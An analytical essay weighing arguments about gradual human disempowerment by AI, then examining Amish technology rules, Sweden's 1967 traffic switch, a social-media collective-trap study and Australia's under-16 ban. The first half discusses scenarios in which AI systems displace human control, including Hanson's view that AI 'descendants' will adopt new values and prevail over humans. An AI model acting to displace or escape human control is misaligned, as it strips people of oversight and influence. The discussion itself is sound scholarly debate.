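In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues rely too heavily on technological determinism. The strong form of this view holds that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. A weaker form accepts that society also influences technology but treats technical progress as the main force. Jedlička objects that their scenario includes feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it, and that it leaves too little room for conflict and collective action.

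Workers have often resisted new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 striking American screenwriters demanded limits on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers whom AI threatens are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier protesters. Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the possibility that fear of AI's future abilities could change how it develops before it has them.

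Events in 2026 support part of this criticism. In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, attacked what he called a widespread unspoken belief that people will inevitably give up their leading role. Ball agrees that individually sensible decisions to delegate can together remove people from control, but he denies that this is unavoidable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling it "a terrible idea" to turn government over to AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reports that members of Congress want to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

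Yet people can oppose a result and still help to bring it about. Amodei wants people to make political decisions but also thinks it is often desirable for AI to complete whole tasks on its own. Mowshowitz objects that AI companies have no real plan for keeping people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues never claimed that anyone wanted disempowerment, so AI executives' opposition to it is weak evidence that it won't happen. A binding law that slowed automation for years would be much better evidence.

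The charge of determinism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, redistribution and protest, though mainly to explain why they might fail. Their reasoning is also closer to Dafoe's 2015 argument than to determinism. He argued that people may be free to make uncompetitive choices for a while, but economic and military rivalry limits which choices survive. An opponent of this argument has to show that people can coordinate against the pressure, not just that they will resist it.

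The machine breakers resisted, but the machines spread anyway. Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of such resistance was often short-lived, that suppressed revolts can strengthen the existing order, and that the gradual scenario might unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted it. A strike is powerful while an employer needs the strikers, so resistance may work best before most people feel much harm. In Social Europe's *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, the economist Dani Rodrik argues that companies, professions and governments can choose AI's role together, but will need to set limits deliberately because its immediate benefits are so tempting.

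### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control for a different reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but spread slowly. New methods have to become useful products, and organisations then have to change how they work before the products have much effect. Narayanan and Kapoor predict this will take decades and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They do not claim to know what would come after that.

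In a later essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects. For example, AI may find promising drugs sooner while clinical trials still take years. They use "technological determinism" for the belief that superintelligence will simply overcome such obstacles. They also report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that AI agents had produced on their own, and they see a widening gap between AI's success on easily checked tasks and its success on open-ended ones.

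Slow adoption would give people time to notice and correct problems, but it answers only part of the argument, because gradual disempowerment could also take decades. Some obstacles to AI are also points where people exercise influence. For example, an official who must approve a decision slows it down, and a government that wants efficiency may remove that official. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want to reform institutions so that AI's benefits arrive faster, and they sensibly reject preserving every procedure. But the reforms would have to distinguish needless delay from useful control, and competition gives organisations a reason to call any delay needless.

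The two sides disagree most about supervision. If organisations still need skilled people to oversee AI, people keep much of their leverage. If AI can supervise AI more cheaply and at least as well, the new jobs could disappear as the old ones did.

### Have descendants always gone their own way?

Hanson accepts much of the forecast but doubts that it is unusual. In *AI is Acceleration*, on Overcoming Bias (2026), he points out that descendants have always changed their values, even when their ancestors disapproved, and have eventually become strong enough to win most conflicts with them. He regards AI systems as descendants too, because people make them and they inherit many human features. He therefore expects them to adopt new priorities and prevail over humans. Preventing this would require powers over descendants that no generation has ever had.

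A rule strong enough to keep every successor faithful to present values would itself be a form of value lock-in, which is a serious challenge to anyone who wants to preserve human influence forever. Medieval Europeans would have hated many modern values, and most people today are glad that medieval Europeans could not impose theirs on later generations.

The comparison with children has limits. Human children share their parents' basic needs and usually take over after their parents have grown old, whereas AI could displace people in middle age. Hanson himself expects wages to fall below what a human needs to live on once AI can do nearly all work, and he advises people to insure themselves against losing their jobs. Nobody knows which AI systems are conscious. If they feel nothing, a future that belonged to them would contain no one for whom life could go well, which Bostrom has compared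 to a Disneyland with no children.

Hanson's history therefore gives people a good reason not to lock in today's values, but a weaker reason to give up influence during their own lifetimes. They can let their successors disagree with them and still insist on keeping a vote, an income and the right to refuse.

### Observations that would help decide

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major corporate decisions it makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and whether people can still understand the laws. No single figure would settle the dispute. A fall in labour's share of income, for instance, would matter less if people owned the machines and could still change the laws.

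| Matter to observe | Would support a lasting loss of influence | Would support another view |
|---|---|---|
| Human supervisors | AI replaces them without more errors or complaints | Their number and authority grow, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect |
| Organisations that limit AI | They steadily lose customers or territory to others | They keep their place, or laws protect them |
| Protest and legislation | Large protests bring no lasting limits | Protests redirect the technology, as Jedlička expects |
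| Different countries | Citizens lose influence under very different institutions | The results vary widely from country to country |
| Governments funded by taxes on AI | They cut citizens' rights once they need them less | Voters keep their rights and change policy |
| Values of successive AI systems | A chosen set of values survives repeated retraining, as MacAskill's mechanisms require | Values keep drifting, as Hanson expects |

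Data on reversals would be especially useful for judging whether a loss of human influence is permanent. Suppose hospitals, banks and public offices recorded each decision they handed to AI and whether they later took it back. If about 10 percent of these arrangements ended every year, however old they were, delegation would look much like other practices that people can drop. If the rate fell quickly towards zero as arrangements aged, even where the people affected wanted a change, the case for a permanent loss would be stronger. Researchers would have to account for organisations dropping the worst systems first, which makes the remaining arrangements look harder to reverse than they are.

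## Communities that refused or reversed a technology

Some communities have tried to choose a technology together instead of leaving the result to separate decisions. Anyone who tries this faces a problem of timing, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). One of Collingridge's examples was the car, whose design and use would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution that millions of cars would cause.

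*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people learn about a new technology's effects late because its design is still changing and many effects appear only after people use it widely and build other things around it. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, the subsidy needed to win people back from the leading technology grows with its advantage, which helps explain why control gets harder.

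Suppose it costs $1 million to alter a device when it is new and $30 million once everyone owns one, and one device in twenty turns out to be harmful. Altering all twenty early would cost $20 million, less than the $30 million needed to fix the harmful one late. But early alteration works only if someone knows what to alter, and it might spoil the nineteen harmless devices. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that Collingridge's problem is not a true dilemma, and the example supports a modest version of that view. The problem becomes easier if people can learn about harms sooner or make late changes more cheaply.

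### How Amish churches decide

The Amish are a Christian group of more than 400,000 people, nearly all in North America. According to Elizabethtown College, a centre of Amish studies in Pennsylvania, they use modern technology selectively. They reject television outright but readily buy gas grills and workshop tools. They fear that mass media would bring in foreign values and that cars would weaken ties between neighbours, but they don't think technology is evil in itself.

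According to Wetmore's *Amish Technology* (2007), the Amish want each technology to reinforce their religion and way of life, including values such as humility, equality and simplicity. A device that is merely harmless does not meet this test. A horse-drawn buggy fits these values because it is slow and modest, whereas a car offers speed, glamour and a way to show off.

Among the Amish, decisions about technology rest mainly with the church district, a group of roughly 20 to 40 families who worship in one another's homes. Its rules, called the *Ordnung*, are mostly unwritten. A new device often arrives when one member starts using it. If nobody objects, it may become accepted without a formal decision. If someone complains, the bishop and ministers discuss it and may either ask the member to stop or allow a trial while they watch the effects. Twice a year, before communion, the baptised members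 meet and say whether they agree with the rules. Serious disagreement can delay communion, so leaders have good reason to settle disputes first. Neighbouring districts can reach different decisions about the same device.

Non-Amish neighbours have often owned a device for years before an Amish district considers it, so the district can learn about the device's effects before its own members depend on it. This avoids much of Collingridge's problem, but only because other people have taken the risk. A whole country, or the world, has fewer outside examples to learn from.

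### The telephone at the end of the lane

In the early 1900s, some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones at home. Around 1909 church leaders told them to take the phones out. Gossip on shared lines had caused trouble, and people who could telephone had less reason to visit. A group left the Lancaster church around then, partly over the telephone but more over how to treat former members.

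The church later compromised. In the 1930s several families asked for a phone they could share, mainly to reach a doctor in an emergency. Leaders agreed on the condition that it stay out of the house, and small wooden phone booths gradually appeared at the ends of farm lanes. The Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way* quotes the sociologist Donald Kraybill, who calls this kind of bargain "negotiating with modernity".

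A shared phone can be better than either a ban or a phone in every house. In a hypothetical district of 30 families, a home phone is worth $100 a year to the family that has it, but that family then visits less, which costs each of the other 29 families $4.

| Rule | Benefit to each family | Loss from others' phone use | Result for each family |
|---|---|---|---|
| No phones | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A phone in every house | $100 | $116 | −$16 |
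| Shared phones outdoors | $60 | $29 | +$31 |

The last row assumes that an outdoor phone is less convenient but each family's use of it costs every other family only $1. Any one family would still gain another $40 by putting a phone in its kitchen, because most of the harm would fall on its neighbours. The arrangement therefore needs a rule that people keep enforcing.

The Amish treat cars in a similar way. Members may not own one, but *Lessons of Amish Hackers* (Kelly, 2010) describes men who hire vans with outside drivers to take them to work. Electricity is harder to limit. An inverter lets a battery run ordinary household appliances, which worries some Amish because it could also power a television, according to Peaceful Societies, a university website that summarises Wetmore's article.

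### What the limits cost

These rules make it harder to earn a living. As other carpentry shops industrialised, Amish shops could not compete, according to CSPO's *We're becoming a bit more Amish*. Without those shops, more members would have had to work for outsiders, away from their community and its religious holidays. The churches gradually allowed tools driven by compressed air. For *Amish Workarounds*, Ems interviewed business owners in northern Indiana who had devised complicated ways to stay competitive without breaking the rules. These owners struggled to reconcile their income with their family and religious values.

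The church can excommunicate a baptised member who wants more freedom than the district allows, breaks the rules and refuses to repent. Relatives may then refuse to eat at the same table as that person or do business with them. People who leave before baptism usually avoid this, but they still have to start again with only eight years of schooling and few friends outside the church.

In many Amish settlements, well over four-fifths of young people choose baptism. This suggests that many of them value Amish life, but it is weak evidence that they all approve of the rules, because leaving is so hard.

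The Amish review process has not stopped unplanned change. Phones moved from the lane to the workshop, and in some districts members now carry them. Each step had a practical reason, and a business owner who accepts one exception may soon need another. The Amish have slowed such changes and kept many technologies out of their homes, but their current practices result partly from small concessions.

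### Sweden changes sides

In the 1950s, Swedes drove on the left, but people in Norway, Denmark and Finland drove on the right. Most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, so drivers sat next to the verge and could not easily see past a lorry before overtaking. In a referendum in October 1955, about 83 percent of voters chose to keep driving on the left. The result was not binding, and in 1963, as traffic kept growing, parliament voted to switch to the right.

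Drivers could not have switched sides gradually. In a simple example, when two cars meet, each driver gains 10 points if both keep left and 12 if both keep right, but loses 100 if they choose different sides.

| Share of other drivers who keep right | Average result of keeping left | Average result of keeping right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | −100 |
| 25% | −17.5 | −72 |
| 50% | −45 | −44 |
| 75% | −72.5 | −16 |
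| 100% | −100 | 12 |

Driving on the right is better if everyone does it, but a single driver gains by switching only after almost half of the others have switched. Until then, each additional driver who switches makes the roads more dangerous. Subsidizing early switchers, which might work for a keyboard or a video format, would cause crashes. Even a voluntary switch on an agreed date would be risky, because a driver who expected many others to ignore the date would do better to ignore it too. Swedes knew when to switch, and because the law required it, they could be confident that everyone else would switch at the same time.

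The Swedish government set the switch to driving on the right for Sunday, 3 September 1967, known as Dagen H after *högertrafik* (right-hand traffic). Officials had four years to prepare. Workers rebuilt junctions and replaced or moved about 360,000 road signs. Bus companies bought new vehicles or put doors on the other side of old ones. The government sent information to every household, and reminders appeared on milk cartons and in a pop song.

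Most private traffic had to stay off the roads from one o'clock that morning. At ten to five, the remaining vehicles stopped, moved carefully to the right-hand side and stopped again. At five o'clock they drove on.

Swedish authorities recorded 125 traffic accidents on the following Monday, none of them fatal, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays. Road deaths fell from 1,313 in 1966 to 1,077 in 1967, but by 1969 accident rates had returned to their earlier level. Temporary speed limits and unusually careful driving probably explain most of the improvement. The figures show that a country could change sides safely, but they are poor evidence that driving on the right saved lives in the long run.

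Sweden dealt with Collingridge's problem by accepting a late, expensive switch to driving on the right and making it all at once. The number of cars had more than doubled since the referendum, so waiting longer would have raised the cost. Afterward, the switch needed little enforcement because no driver could gain by going back to the left. As with railway gauge, nobody had to change their moral views.

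The referendum makes the case a weaker model of democratic choice. Swedes obeyed a decision that most voters had opposed, which shows that people can accept an authority without agreeing with it. Parliament was entitled to overrule the vote, and the preparations gave opponents time to object. But a government could use the same methods to impose a change that people had better reasons to reject.

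### Paying for everyone to leave

People may also keep using social media, Sunstein's example of a "product trap", even though they would prefer to quit together. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for such a trap among more than 1,000 American college students.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues first asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would need to give up their account for four weeks while everyone else carried on. A computer would then draw a random offer, and a student selected for the study would receive it only if it was at least as high as their minimum. Students who exaggerated their minimum therefore risked losing an offer they would have liked. The researchers later asked about leaving when other participating students at the same university were also leaving. The averages below match those in the team's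 summary for policymakers, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

| Arrangement for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student leaves after the others have been offered money to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participating students leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

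Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would pay something for everyone to leave. The alternative to using TikTok is being left out while others use it, so the usual inference that people benefit from a product they keep using fails here. On average, users are $24 worse off than they would be on a campus without TikTok, yet they would have to be paid $55 to quit on their own. Being the only one without it must therefore be about $79 worse than being on a campus where nobody has it. The corresponding figure for Instagram is $53.

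Users who wanted an app to disappear most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for continuing to use it. Among all participants, 57 percent said they would prefer a world without TikTok, and 58 percent said the same of Instagram. Only 5 percent said this about map apps, which have little to do with social life.

### Do these prices measure welfare?

Students disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. The median TikTok user would pay $10 for everyone to leave, but the median Instagram user would need to receive $10. More than half of Instagram users therefore did not want to pay for a shared exit, and a minority with strong feelings made the average negative. A campus-wide shutdown would harm students who like the app, even if the others gained more.

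The sample was also self-selected. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to join the part of the study that could require them to leave the app. Among Instagram users who refused, 39 percent preferred a world without the app, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed, so the negative averages might well shrink or disappear in a representative sample.

Nobody experienced the shared exit either, because the researchers promised to carry it out only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and they never did. Students in the Instagram study put the chance of this happening at 45 percent on average, and those who thought it more likely did not value the app more highly. Disbelief therefore probably does not explain the results, but people may still be wrong about how they would feel after four weeks without an app. Several members of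 the team also founded Nomo, a company that organises group breaks from social media, so independent replication would be valuable.

People who leave one app together may just move to another, and perhaps become trapped there too. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 800 University of Chicago undergraduates who agreed to limit TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they cut from those two apps, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps. Earlier studies of people who quit an app on their own mostly found much less switching. The Chicago challenge had no randomised control group, so its evidence is only suggestive.

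Swedish drivers had no reason to return to the left after everyone else had moved to the right. The experiment suggests that social media is different, and that many people would be tempted to return after a shared exit, as an Amish family might be tempted to install a phone in its kitchen. When the other students had offers to leave TikTok, the average user still wanted $39 to leave too. This is not quite the value of being the last user, because some of the other students would have stayed.

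### Australia's minimum age of 16

On 10 December 2025, Australia became the first country to require large social media platforms to keep people under 16 from having accounts. The government acted out of concern for children's mental and physical health. The law covers platforms such as TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, which must take "reasonable steps" to comply. It does not punish children or parents. Platforms face fines of up to A$99 million, according to The Straits Times' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step*.

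*Early Lessons from Australia's Teen Social Media Ban* (Jahangir and Scott, 2026) reports that the platforms had removed or restricted more than 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026. This figure is weak evidence of success, because one child may have several accounts, including old ones, and can open another. *Early days, early insights* (2026), by the Australian regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, provides better evidence. It compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, shortly before the law took effect and about three months afterwards.

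| Survey answer | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child says most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Child says those without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parent feels pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
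| Parent does not know that the child used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Use fell less than account ownership because children can watch many videos without logging in, or borrow someone else's account. Some children had lied about their age, but many had not needed to. Half of the children who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, calls this the most important number in the survey, which the centre helped to design.

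Children's wellbeing and offline activities changed little or not at all, and 65 percent said the law had not affected them. The children used messaging services and online games more often. Such early results cannot show whether the law would improve children's lives if platforms enforced it. The survey also has no comparison group, so school holidays or the children growing older could have affected the answers.

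Incomplete enforcement might even make some children worse off. A rough estimate assumes that the $79 loss from being the only student without TikTok shrinks in proportion to the number of others who leave. If 80 percent stay, a student who loses their account is $63 worse off than on a campus without TikTok, compared with $24 if they keep it. Losing the account would help only if fewer than about 30 percent of the others stayed. These figures come from American adults, and Australian children may feel differently. Only a small proportion of children in the regulator's survey described problems such as feeling less connected.

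Later evidence does not show a sharp fall in use. In June, Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, reported a study in which 85 percent of Australians aged 12 to 15 still used social media. In August a government minister, Andrew Leigh, compared the law to minimum drinking ages, which people also break, according to The Straits Times' *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online*. The comparison is fair as a defence of an imperfect rule. Unlike underage drinking, though, staying on a platform makes classmates who leave harder to reach, so each child who stays gives others a reason to stay.

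Enforcement is becoming stricter. *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October the government was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Meta has blocked more than 1.5 million accounts and says it is using AI to find others, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Social Media-Verbot* (2026). The law may not survive a challenge in Australia's highest court, where Reddit and a libertarian group argued in November that it wrongly restricts young people's political speech. The judges have yet to rule.

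Other governments are acting before the results are known. Several countries have followed Australia, and the European Union is planning common rules, according to stol.it's *Meta sperrte in Australien 1,5 Millionen Teenager-Konten*. In October the European Commission extended a pause on national bills for another year. Britain consulted in 2026 on whether to set a minimum age. By late 2025, nine US states had passed laws on minors' use of social media, though some require a parent's permission or limit personalised feeds instead of banning accounts.

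### Authority, alternatives and timing

Swedish drivers and Amish families both obeyed an authority they accepted, even when they disliked its decision. Australia's law has a similar advantage among parents, about two-thirds of whom support it. But the companies that must carry it out earn money from young users, and the regulator's survey did not ask children whether they supported it.

When a community restricts a technology, the alternative has to be as clear as the rule. When Sweden switched to driving on the right, drivers knew which side to use from five o'clock, and an Amish family without a phone knew where to find the shared one. Dutch campaigners who asked cities to restrict cars could point to the bicycle. A child who loses Instagram may find that some friends have moved to a messaging service, some to a game, and the rest nowhere. Getting a school's parents to agree on one place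 for children to talk might help more than blocking another app.

People also need to give up a technology at the same time. Railway companies agreed to convert to a shared gauge, and California's cage-free rules apply to every seller at once. Australia also set a date for children to leave social media, but the platforms checked ages at their own pace, so children could never expect their friends to leave when they did.

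In Sweden, having everyone change at the same time was nearly enough, because the new rule then needed little enforcement. A limit on phones or social media needs continued enforcement, or a norm strong enough to replace it. The fall in the share of Australian children who think their peers use social media may therefore matter more than the number of blocked accounts. Parents of children aged 10 to 12, many of whom have never had an account, also reported less pressure to allow one. If those children reach 16 without feeling left out, the rule should become easier to keep. The regulator plans to survey the families again in late 2027, when the youngest children will be about 12.
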